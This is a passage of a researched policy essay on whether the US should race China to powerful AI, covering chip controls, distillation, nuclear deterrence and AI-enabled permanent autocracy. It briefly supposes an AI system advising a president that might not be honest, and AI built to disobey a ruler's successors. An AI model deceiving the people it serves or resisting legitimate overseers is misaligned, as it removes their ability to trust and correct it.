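Smuggling gets chips into China itself. Restricted Nvidia chips worth $10 billion have reportedly reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 chips, several times as many as a run of 10^26 operations needs. They are presumably scattered among many owners, which makes them less useful for a single large run. Export controls can reduce this supply without ending it. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

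Distillation needs fewer chips because another developer has already trained the stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of distilling on a large scale and has barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from its models, wherever they operate. Distillation may also leave a model with uneven abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as an explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at cyber exploits. A distilled model learns only what its makers got the stronger model to demonstrate, and American companies block many requests for exploits.

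To distil a model, a lab has to be able to query it. If American companies keep their best models for internal use, as Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to do, distillation will get Chinese labs only to the level of the public models.

Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has no such limit, because the thief gets the model itself. Aschenbrenner feared that China would use a stolen model to overtake the United States by pushing through the intelligence explosion with less caution. This is the most plausible way for a country that is behind to finish first, but the stolen model needs chips to run on. With one eleventh of the compute, China could run about one eleventh as many copies, which together would do research more slowly than the American ones unless the United States had chosen to slow down. Algorithms would be easier to steal than weights, since a few people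 can carry the important ideas in their heads. If algorithms matter as much as Kaplan believes, more of the effort that now goes into chips should go into guarding them.

### Whether China is trying to be first

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk at Cambridge, argues in "The most dangerous fiction" (2026) that American talk of a two-sided race to superintelligence goes beyond the evidence about China. Rendall and colleagues cite the chapter for a related point, that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they have no concrete evidence of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way. They count a country as racing only if its main aim in frontier AI is to reach AGI before anyone else, so a government could spend heavily on AI for growth, prestige and weapons without racing by their definition.

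According to Anthropic, Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors, and the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power. Chinese military strategists see AI as the way to catch up with and then surpass the American armed forces. But the big semiconductor programmes, such as Made in China 2025, began years before the export controls and before anyone in government talked much about AGI. They are what one would expect from a state that wants its own chip industry, whatever its reasons.

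China's official plans are mostly about using AI. Beijing's AI+ Initiative prioritises spreading AI through the economy and the state, and the government puts similar weight on "embodied intelligence", or AI in robots and other machines. Anthropic reads this as a serious competitive strategy, and it may well be one. But it differs from a crash programme to build superintelligence, which would put scarce chips into research and training ahead of factories and public services.

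China's labs are a better example of racing than its government. Moonshot built Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and labs that had published their models openly have started to keep the best ones to themselves. In September, the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) described both the US and China as racing to develop more powerful models while voicing concern about the risks. The two governments also showed signs of restraint, such as an agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Countries can race and still keep a hotline, as the Cold War showed, but the agreement suggests that both governments take advanced AI seriously.

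Aschenbrenner replies to the sceptics that intentions can change fast. He compared China to Google in late 2022, which looked hopelessly behind OpenAI until it began to try. He expected the Party to start taking AGI seriously once AI began to automate software engineering and bring in large revenues. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already have a crucial role in AI engineering, yet they found in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. That counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner's prediction, but not decisively, because a secret programme would look much the same from outside, at least until its demand for chips and electricity revealed it.

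The evidence suggests that China is trying hard to stay near the frontier of AI and that several of its companies want to be ahead. But there is no good public evidence that its leaders have made being first to superintelligence a national goal.

### How much depends on democracies racing

The third claim in premise 1 is about timing, which affects how much racing would help. If powerful AI is a year or two away, China has little time to build the chip factories it lacks, and the United States is likely to get there first without special effort. If it is ten years away, China may well have those factories, but a sprint in 2026 would do little to affect who gets there first. Racing makes the most difference if powerful AI is close and the two countries are nearly level.

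Advocates of a lead fear that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called this argument "absolutely correct". He proposed using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years, then spending six months of it on making AI safe. With a measured lead of four to nine months, a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. By November 2026, Amodei nevertheless wanted to slow frontier AI development while keeping export controls and seeking coordination with China. He still rejected a pause, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build AI first.

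Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies cap the share of compute they devote to making models more capable. They estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If only American companies complied and Chinese progress continued at the same speed, China would go from seven months behind to five months ahead. But some of that progress comes from distilling American models and learning from American methods. If the American frontier stood still, Chinese labs would probably catch up quite soon and then have to advance on their own with much less compute. Nobody knows how fast they would progress, because there has always been an American model ahead of theirs since 2023.

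How much racing reduces the risk also depends on the alternative. Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 10 percent chance of being first if the United States races, and a 15 percent chance if American companies develop AI at an ordinary commercial pace behind strict chip controls and good security. Racing then removes only five of those 15 percentage points of risk. If the alternative is a long American halt that China ignores, its chance of being first might be 60 percent, and racing would remove 50 points. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a third alternative in mind, in which both countries hold back. China's chance of being first might then be no higher than in a race, provided that each side could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

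## Would being first give a decisive advantage?

A country that builds powerful AI a few months before anyone else has, at first, only better software. Premise 2 is that it could turn this into enough strength to overpower every rival. Aschenbrenner describes five stages: AI takes over AI research, the lead widens, military research speeds up, factories build the new weapons in huge numbers, and the weapons disarm other countries, including nuclear powers. A country that completed only some of these stages would be stronger than before but could not dictate to everyone else.

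### How a small lead could grow

The country ahead when an intelligence explosion begins might extend its lead with each generation of AI, which Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". This requires AI to do the research itself, not just help people with it. More evidence that it can do this appeared in 2026. In January Amodei reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every applicant who had taken one of Anthropic's engineering tests, but cautioned that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. In October Rendall and colleagues wrote that the work of coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of an intelligence explosion. Neither observation shows AI running the whole cycle alone, from choosing a research question to training its successor.

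A lead also widens only if improvements don't get harder to find as AI gets better. In a simple model, AI does all the research, and its research ability, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^p. Two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If p = 1, growth is exponential and the leader's ability stays a fixed multiple of the follower's. If ability doubles every three months, for example, the leader's is always four times the follower's. If p is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last and the multiple keeps growing, which is the runaway case. If p is below 1, the multiple shrinks towards 1, and being six months behind matters less and less.

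Nobody knows the value of p. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Brundage and Werner on diminishing returns to computing power and data, which make it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. They add that better algorithms might avoid those diminishing returns. If Kaplan is right that algorithms have driven most recent progress, a runaway lead is somewhat more plausible, although algorithms are also the easiest thing for a rival to copy.

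### What a lead is worth in years

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive technological lead in war is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which at least matched the American-led coalition in numbers and had plenty of time to dig in. According to Situational Awareness, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, sensors, tank sights, aircraft and early stealth. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

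The step from three years to 30 is a multiplication:

effective lead = calendar lead × research speed-up

In "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" (2025), which Rendall and colleagues quote, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered it likely that a century's worth of technological progress would happen in a decade if nobody agrees to slow AI down. At that tenfold speed-up, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace, and a 24-month lead would equal 20 years, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range for the Gulf War. China's measured lag in 2026, four to nine months, would equal about three to seven and a half years. For a six-month lead to match the Gulf War range, research would have to run 40 to 60 times faster than it does now.

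Many AI experts consider a tenfold speed-up plausible. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 of them, more than half of the respondents saw at least a 50% chance of a larger one within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But this is a forecast, and the speed-up would vary greatly between fields. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written from the Los Alamos National Laboratory's point of view, gives some examples. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, predictions of protein structure would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. An AI search identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, whereas older methods had been finding about 2,500 a year.

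These are advances in calculation, and someone still has to make a material before it can become armour. Generous and colleagues expect the largest gains on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as code-breaking or the design of shaped charges. Six mathematicians might need a year and a million dollars to produce one promising idea for factoring large numbers, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand for a few hundred dollars. Most of those ideas can be worthless, as long as a computer can tell which one works. Torpedo designs can't be tested this cheaply, because somebody has to build and fire each one.

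The time needed for building and testing weapons shrinks the effective lead. Suppose AI makes the intellectual part of weapons development ten times faster, but a share f of the work, mostly building and testing, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is then 1/(f + (1 − f)/10).

| Share of work at the old speed | Overall speed-up | A 6-month lead is worth | A 24-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
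| None | 10 | 5 years | 20 years |
| 10 percent | 5.3 | 2.6 years | 10.5 years |
| 20 percent | 3.6 | 1.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 50 percent | 1.8 | 11 months | 3.6 years |

If a fifth of the work is stuck at the old speed, no amount of extra intelligence can raise the overall speed-up above five.

Mass production takes time as well. In 1991 the United States already had thousands of its better weapons and crews trained to use them, while a lead in AI is at first a lead in designs. If it takes 12 months to get a new weapon into service, a country with a six-month lead will have no new weapons in service when its rival reaches the same level of AI. A country with a 24-month lead would have weapons in service based on 12 months of research, equivalent to ten years' worth at the tenfold rate. Its weapons could stay ahead after that, since the rival would face the same delays, but by then the rival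 could use its own powerful AI to look for countermeasures.

Present delays are much longer than 12 months. The US Navy began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Some of that delay comes from peacetime habits, which a frightened government could drop. But the political scientist James Fearon (2025), writing in the RAND Corporation volume *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that better ideas would remove the rest. He says a brilliant design for a drone swarm still has to pass through factories and military organisations, where people disagree about thousands of small decisions and keep information from one another.

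Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve the production problem. Once they can do physical work, they can build more factories and more robots, and he imagines economies growing by tens of percent a year and producing billions of drones. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that military hardware could become ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s even without such robots, because most of the cost of aerospace hardware is office work, which AI could automate.

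The evidence comes from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 percent, and the direct cost of what they sell 31 to 51 percent. If AI cut the first two items by 90 percent and left direct costs alone, total costs would fall to between 38 and 56 percent of their present level. That is a large reduction, but closer to twofold than tenfold. A tenfold reduction would require direct costs to fall by almost 90 percent too. Pimpale suggests that some of them could fall, since a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. The costs of welding, fuel and launch operations look harder to cut without robots.

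### How far ahead is far enough

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether there is a level of AI that would dominate every level below it. If AI improves in many small steps, an actor with AI at level 30 may dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Being first would then give a decisive advantage only if the lead were big.

A lead of a given number of months amounts to more levels when progress is faster. If each level takes six months, a country that is six months ahead is one level ahead. If an intelligence explosion shortens each level to two weeks, the same six months put it 13 levels ahead. The objection is therefore strong if progress is steady and weak if it is explosive, and Aschenbrenner assumes explosive progress when he writes that a lead of mere months could be decisive.

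Even a lead of many levels gives a military advantage only once the armed forces can use it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023), who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and thought it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics limits how fast anyone can make them. History favours the sceptics, and it is the only evidence about how armies absorb technologies of this kind. It may be a poor guide to AI, though, because past technologies did not improve themselves or help to plan their own adoption.

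Aschenbrenner answers that the first superintelligences might not need mass production. Hacking could shut down an enemy's forces, and fairly small drone swarms could threaten its leaders and their families. Hacking is the route to a quick victory least exposed to the delays described above, because it needs computers but hardly any factories.

A rival could eliminate a lead in software overnight by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced states, and they doubt that any company could reach level four or five within a few months. The thief would still need chips to run the model. A government that saw itself falling behind might also sabotage or attack its rival's data centres, which would slow the leader down but make war much more likely.

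### Disarming a nuclear power

China and Russia, unlike Iraq, can destroy American cities, so even a country with the best army in the world could not safely invade them. They have second-strike capability, meaning their nuclear forces would survive an attack and could retaliate. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States. Before it had nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now nobody can invade it without unacceptable losses, and that would still be true if AI made the American economy several times larger.

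In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways to remove a country's second-strike capability, all of which become easier with AI. An attacker could destroy the weapons before anyone launched them, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

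To destroy the weapons, an attacker would have to find all of them and hit them almost simultaneously. Suppose there are 100 submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. With a 99.9 percent chance for each, the probability rises to about 90 percent. That still leaves roughly a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation, and a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. In reality the chances would be linked, because a sensor flaw could hide several submarines at once and a breakthrough could expose them all.

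Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of such an attack succeeding, since nobody can rehearse it. It would involve thousands of steps, and the simulations would rest on guesses about the enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located every Chinese nuclear weapon. A leader might come to trust a system that had been right about everything else for a year, but would also need to believe it was honest, which its developers might not be able to verify.

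#### Submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest target. Seawater blocks radar, sound becomes distorted as it travels, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. Winter-Levy explains how AI might still find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. In Pimpale's more specific plan, radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, laser satellites would look for stationary ones down to 200 metres in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow whatever the satellites found. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer report that China is already working on a similar system in the western Pacific, with sensors from the seabed to space.

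Recent technical assessments give reasons to doubt that missile submarines will soon become easy to find. Stefanick (2025) expects measures to protect submarines to improve faster than the means of finding them, and thinks submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for the next 20 years and beyond. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI analysis of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection, and that the gains would be gradual. He considers a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

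The two assessments are less reassuring about an intelligence explosion than about ordinary progress, however, because if research ran ten times faster, 20 years of it would fit into two. Even then, faster research could not change how seawater absorbs radar, and somebody would still have to build the sensors and spread them across millions of square miles of ocean, some of it guarded by the other side's navy.

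Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that China and Russia use, look more vulnerable. Finding them in satellite images is the kind of pattern recognition that AI already does well. Once AI had narrowed the search, an attacker could bombard the remaining area with nuclear warheads without knowing the launchers' exact positions. The defender could respond with netting over roads, decoy trucks, faster driving and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites, most of which are cheap. AI could also help the defender hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may make deception more effective and act as a "fog of war machine".

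#### Missile defence

Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel with about 300 missiles, of which Israeli, American and allied defences reportedly stopped 99 percent. Intercontinental missiles are much harder to stop because they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, can release decoys among the real warheads, and leave the defender less than half an hour to respond. Winter-Levy puts the cost of a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, at around $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

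Pimpale argues that AI could reverse the economics of missile defence. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The attacker can then always afford to overwhelm the defence. If the interceptor cost $100,000, the defender could build interceptors faster than its enemy could afford missiles, and might place tens of thousands of them in orbit. But that would require a hundredfold fall in cost, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one. In this example, a tenfold fall would make an interceptor cost as much as a missile, before counting decoys or interceptors that miss.

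Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon suggests that a frightened government could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities along drug-trafficking routes, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking airfields there. Such countermeasures may preserve deterrence, but they would make the world considerably more dangerous.

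#### Command systems and cyberattack

An attacker that cannot find the weapons might instead stop the order to fire them. Amodei mentions two ways to do this: manipulating the people who operate nuclear systems, and a cyberattack on the satellites that detect launches. The evidence from 2026 strengthens the proponents' case most on this point. Amodei reported in January that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened on a large scale, including for state espionage. In CAISI's summer tests, Claude Mythos Preview was far better than the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at turning software flaws into working attacks, so a lead of several months can mean a large difference in this skill.

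These results concern ordinary software, but nuclear command networks are among the best protected in the world. Parts of them are cut off from outside networks or aren't digital. The American system has more than 150 components, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Pimpale, who thinks AI could undermine deterrence, considers it unlikely that anyone could hack early-warning systems outright, but expects that AI could confuse or delay them. Nobody can test an attack on the real networks without risking war.

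Silencing the commanders may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, which the captain opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation automatically if its leaders were dead. A cyberattack that delayed a response by an hour could still help an attacker, but only one who could find and destroy nearly all of the weapons in that hour.

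### Whether countermeasures would come in time

Fearon and Amodei disagree most sharply about who can use countermeasures. Amodei holds that defences will work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, because a country with weaker AI could not match the leader's drones in quality or quantity and would lose every contest in cyberspace. Fearon answers that a state with no advanced AI would still have many ways to keep its nuclear weapons safe. Amodei's claim is plausible for drones and hacking but much less so for nuclear retaliation, because decoys and netting need no AI, and the defender has to save only a few weapons while the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them.

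A better argument for Amodei's side is that AI could leave a rival too little time to respond. In the history of nuclear weapons, the side that fell behind always had years to catch up. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy says that this never came close to allowing a disarming strike, and the Soviet Union eventually adapted. If research sped up tenfold, a similar vulnerability could appear within months, and a country that needs 11 years to build a submarine could not build a better one in time. Generous and colleagues share this worry and propose preparing a wide variety of ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. They admit that this could set off an arms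 race.

Fearon also objects to arguments that assume a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, one can imagine a way around any defence, even if that means mind control of the enemy's generals. But racing would then make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power. He prefers to start from what a superintelligence could not do, such as predict which of several plans a general will choose by tossing a coin in private.

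Amodei accepts that deterrence may hold, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on it, and that nobody knows which defences would work against a country of geniuses in a datacentre. This is a good reason to take precautions, and developing powerful AI first is only one of them. Amodei also recommends that nuclear-armed democracies make their deterrents more secure. That would protect them from an autocratic winner whether or not they led in AI, without hurrying anyone's AI research.

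An article in Lawfare argues that the winner of the race to AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and that if AGI threatens deterrence, governments will take great risks to save it, whoever is ahead. So the stronger the case for premise 2, the more dangerous it is to pursue a lead.

### Power short of disarming a rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state subdues its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, but subnuclear dominance requires far less, only better drones, targeting and hacking than anyone else has.

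Amodei thinks this might be enough, whether through a gradual takeover by surveillance and propaganda or through an open attack. A country might attack with a drone swarm and bet that its victim would not start a nuclear war over it. He suggests that this could be a new kind of attack, less severe than a nuclear one but more severe than a conventional one.

One reply comes from Fearon, who argues that a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction than a wrestling match. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the winner is often the side that cares more, even if its army is weaker. A country about to lose its independence cares a great deal, so an attacker could hardly count on its restraint. Fearon also considers it fanciful that AI could persuade a huge majority of a population of whatever its owner wanted, and expects propaganda to produce more distrust and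 division instead. His reply is more convincing about drones than about propaganda, because a government facing an invasion knows it has to decide whether to risk nuclear war, while one slowly losing control over its own politics might not.

The auction also protects territory less when it matters more to the attacker than to its potential defenders. Fearon accepts that AI-enhanced targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, though he guesses that AI will on balance favour the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves when crossing open ground. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and those with nuclear-armed allies depend on an ally's willingness to run nuclear risks for them. An autocracy two years ahead in AI could overwhelm these countries even if it never became able to locate submarines.

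## Would AI make authoritarian rule at home permanent?

Aschenbrenner observes that past dictatorships were never permanent and argues that superintelligence could remove nearly every threat that used to end them. Premise 3 therefore depends on what those threats were and whether AI would remove all of them.

### How dictatorships have ended

Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted the authoritarian leaders who lost power unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, leaving out natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. Of the 303 whose manner of removal is clear, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Svolik calls all of these removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part, so they include Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Popular uprisings removed only 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise.

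Removing a dictator often leaves the dictatorship in place. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group a country's leaders come from. By this definition, Iran had one regime under the shahs and has had another since 1979. About 45 percent of leadership changes ended the regime, and more than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. Leaders lasted about seven years on average, and regimes about twice as long. Military regimes had roughly a 13 percent chance of ending in a given year, and monarchies about 2 percent.

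The main threats to autocrats have changed over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, found that almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s fell to military coups, but fewer than 10 percent did in the decade to 2012. The share who fell to revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. These trends may not last, since coups and uprisings have come in waves for two centuries, according to *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018), which covers more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies. Defeat in war brought down many regimes around the time of Napoleon and again around the end of the Second World War. A leader's natural death was the rarest cause of breakdown, although it can start a struggle among insiders that ends in a coup. Leaders have also often ended their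 own regimes by liberalising them or changing them into something else.

### The people who carry out the orders

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in another town, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned against him. He promised higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to clear the square. Protests spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest, and a firing squad shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

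Svolik counts this as a popular uprising, but it succeeded because soldiers stopped obeying. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that non-violent movements are more likely to succeed than violent ones, partly because they lead officials and security forces to disobey. Some scholars think the armies of Tunisia and Egypt resisted calls for a brutal crackdown in 2011 because they were relatively professional, whereas Syria's largely clan-based security services defended the regime.

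Amodei concludes that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders will tolerate. Coups depend on the same people. As Svolik explains, a dictator rarely controls enough resources to rule alone and has to share power with generals, party officials or business elites. No court can make him keep his promises to them, so they can enforce those promises only by threatening to replace him. If AI could do the work of soldiers, police officers, censors and informers, the ruler would need far fewer allies, and those who remained would be less able to threaten him.

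### The tools said to replace them

Amodei lists four uses of AI that would favour autocracies. Fully autonomous weapons could include millions or billions of armed drones, enough to follow every citizen. AI surveillance could break into computer systems, read all electronic communications and identify people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so. For propaganda, a personal AI agent could get to know someone over years and gradually shape all their opinions. A strategic adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", could work out how best to combine the other three. Aschenbrenner adds near-perfect lie detection, and a robotic army and police force programmed to be "perfectly obedient" to a single leader.

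Between them these tools are supposed to cover every entry in Svolik's count:

| How dictators lost power, 1946–2008 | Number | AI said to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | Surveillance and lie detection; forces that plotters cannot command |
| Popular uprising | 32 | Autonomous police; surveillance; propaganda |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | Propaganda; surveillance |
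| Assassination | 20 | Surveillance |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | Autonomous weapons; strategic advice |

The obedient force is the most important of these. With surveillance alone, a ruler can learn that the army is about to desert him, but he still needs somebody to stop it. In January 2026 Amodei noted that the drones in the war in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. A force that could police a country of China's size would also need factories, spare parts, electricity and technicians. Until robots can build and maintain the force too, the ruler would depend on engineers instead of soldiers. Engineers are fewer and easier to watch, but harder to replace.

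Surveillance would probably help most against coups, because so few people are in a position to stage one. To know what ordinary citizens think, China's rulers have to monitor more than a billion people, but to prevent a coup they can concentrate on several thousand generals, officials and bodyguards. Monitoring so few people takes little compute, and AI well behind the frontier might be good enough.

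Even an accurate lie detector would accuse many innocent people. Suppose a test is right 99 percent of the time, and one in a thousand of 1.4 billion people is plotting against the government. The test would catch nearly all of the 1.4 million plotters, but it would also accuse about 14 million innocent people. A ruthless government might accept that. Errors at the top would be more dangerous to it, because loyal generals who expect a false accusation have a reason to rebel first.

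The evidence is weakest for propaganda. Amodei cites "AI psychosis" and "AI girlfriends" as signs that models can already strongly influence people, but some users' attachment to a chatbot doesn't show that a government could turn most of a population towards one ideology. Fearon, as noted earlier, expects such attempts to produce distrust.

AI might also protect an autocracy without repression, by making it richer. Djuve and colleagues found that low incomes and slow or negative growth were associated with a higher risk of regime breakdown, though more clearly in some periods than in others. If powerful AI brings rapid growth and the government shares the proceeds, fewer people may want to rebel.

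A ruler also has to stay in power while he automates his army. Generals can see that robots will make them dispensable, so they have a strong reason to move against him while they still command troops. Svolik's account of how Stalin escaped his allies' control suggests why they might not. A dictator can take power from his allies in small steps. At each step, they hesitate to rebel because they are unsure of success and could be killed if they fail. After several steps, they are too weak to stop him. Svolik expects this outcome to be rare, but automation suits this gradual approach, since a ruler could introduce drones one unit at a time and justify each purchase by the foreign threat.

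### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on AI already in use comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). They combined reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly three million government contracts. The contracts showed when local police bought facial recognition from any of 7,837 Chinese firms.

Beraja and colleagues first tested whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. Purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the quarter after local unrest increased by one standard deviation. Something else, such as a change in the local economy, might have caused both increases, so the researchers repeated the test using only the part of the unrest that weather could predict. A thunderstorm can keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China, but it has no obvious direct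 effect on police budgets. The estimated effect on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

Whether the technology works is harder to establish, because police buy it where they expect trouble, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how places responded to weather that favours unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in earlier police purchases of AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter, and by at least half when the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference, and neither did AI bought by banks, hospitals or schools, so the result is less likely to merely reflect better-run local governments.

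The study also contains some evidence that AI replaces human enforcers. A year after buying AI, local police forces were hiring fewer people, and a larger share of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. Repression seems to have helped the AI industry. Within two years of a first contract from police in a restive area, firms were producing about 49 percent more software, much of it for commercial customers.

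The estimated reduction of a quarter is somewhat uncertain. It is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level in the basic test, and at the usual 5 percent level once the analysis accounts for population. The count of unrest relies on news reports from a country with heavy censorship. Beraja and colleagues argue that the censors mostly leave local unrest alone, and they found similar patterns for more and less sensitive kinds of event. They say they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

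The larger problem for premise 3 is that the study measures local unrest, much of which involves demands and threats rather than attempts to overthrow anyone. It has no bearing on coups, which removed six times as many dictators as uprisings did. A reduction of a quarter also can't be extrapolated to what powerful AI would do. Facial recognition can identify a person in a crowd, but it cannot read a private conversation and work out who is organising the next protest. Future systems might suppress far more unrest, or people might find ways to organise that the systems miss. The study does show that local authorities in China buy facial recognition tools when they feel threatened, and that the tools help them somewhat.

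### Keeping a government's goals fixed

Even a ruler whom nobody can overthrow will die, and his successor may want something else. Permanent rule therefore requires a way to keep a government's goals from changing. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make this technically feasible, and that an institution run by AI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

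Their argument begins with storage. People forget and reinterpret what their founders wanted, but computers can copy digital information exactly and repair it. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of every bit and regularly restores any copy that differs from the other two. If each copy has an independent one in a million chance of going wrong between checks, the chance that two go wrong between the same checks is about three in a trillion. Keeping more copies lowers that chance further.

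A perfect record of a goal is of little use if later officials can twist its meaning, as the history of constitutions shows. With AGI, the institution could keep AI systems that understand what the founders meant and consult them about situations nobody had foreseen. Other AI systems, which would not age or retire, would carry out the work. The institution could compare them with stored earlier versions and reset them if they had drifted. Keeping copies in many places would protect the institution against disasters.

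Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up and made strong enough to defend itself against outsiders. That fits a world government better than one dictatorship among several. They also address only what is possible, and leave open whether any ruler would choose to build such an institution or manage to do so.

Permanent lock-in is also in some tension with Aschenbrenner's perfectly obedient army. If the machines obey whoever holds office, a reforming successor can order them to stand down, and the lock-in ends. To prevent that, the founder would have to build AI that disobeys his successors. He might hesitate, since he could later change his mind or discover that he had specified his goals badly. His likely successors would also have a strong reason to stop him.

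### What could still bring such a regime down

Any struggle among the elite would be mainly over control of the AI. Some people would have to hold the passwords, approve the updates and decide whom the machines obey, and a plotter who won over a handful of them might gain an entire army at once. A coup could then need fewer participants than it does now. A careful ruler would divide access among rivals, have AI watch them all, and arrange whom the machines should obey after his death. But a named heir has a motive to hasten that death, and dividing access also limits the ruler's own control.

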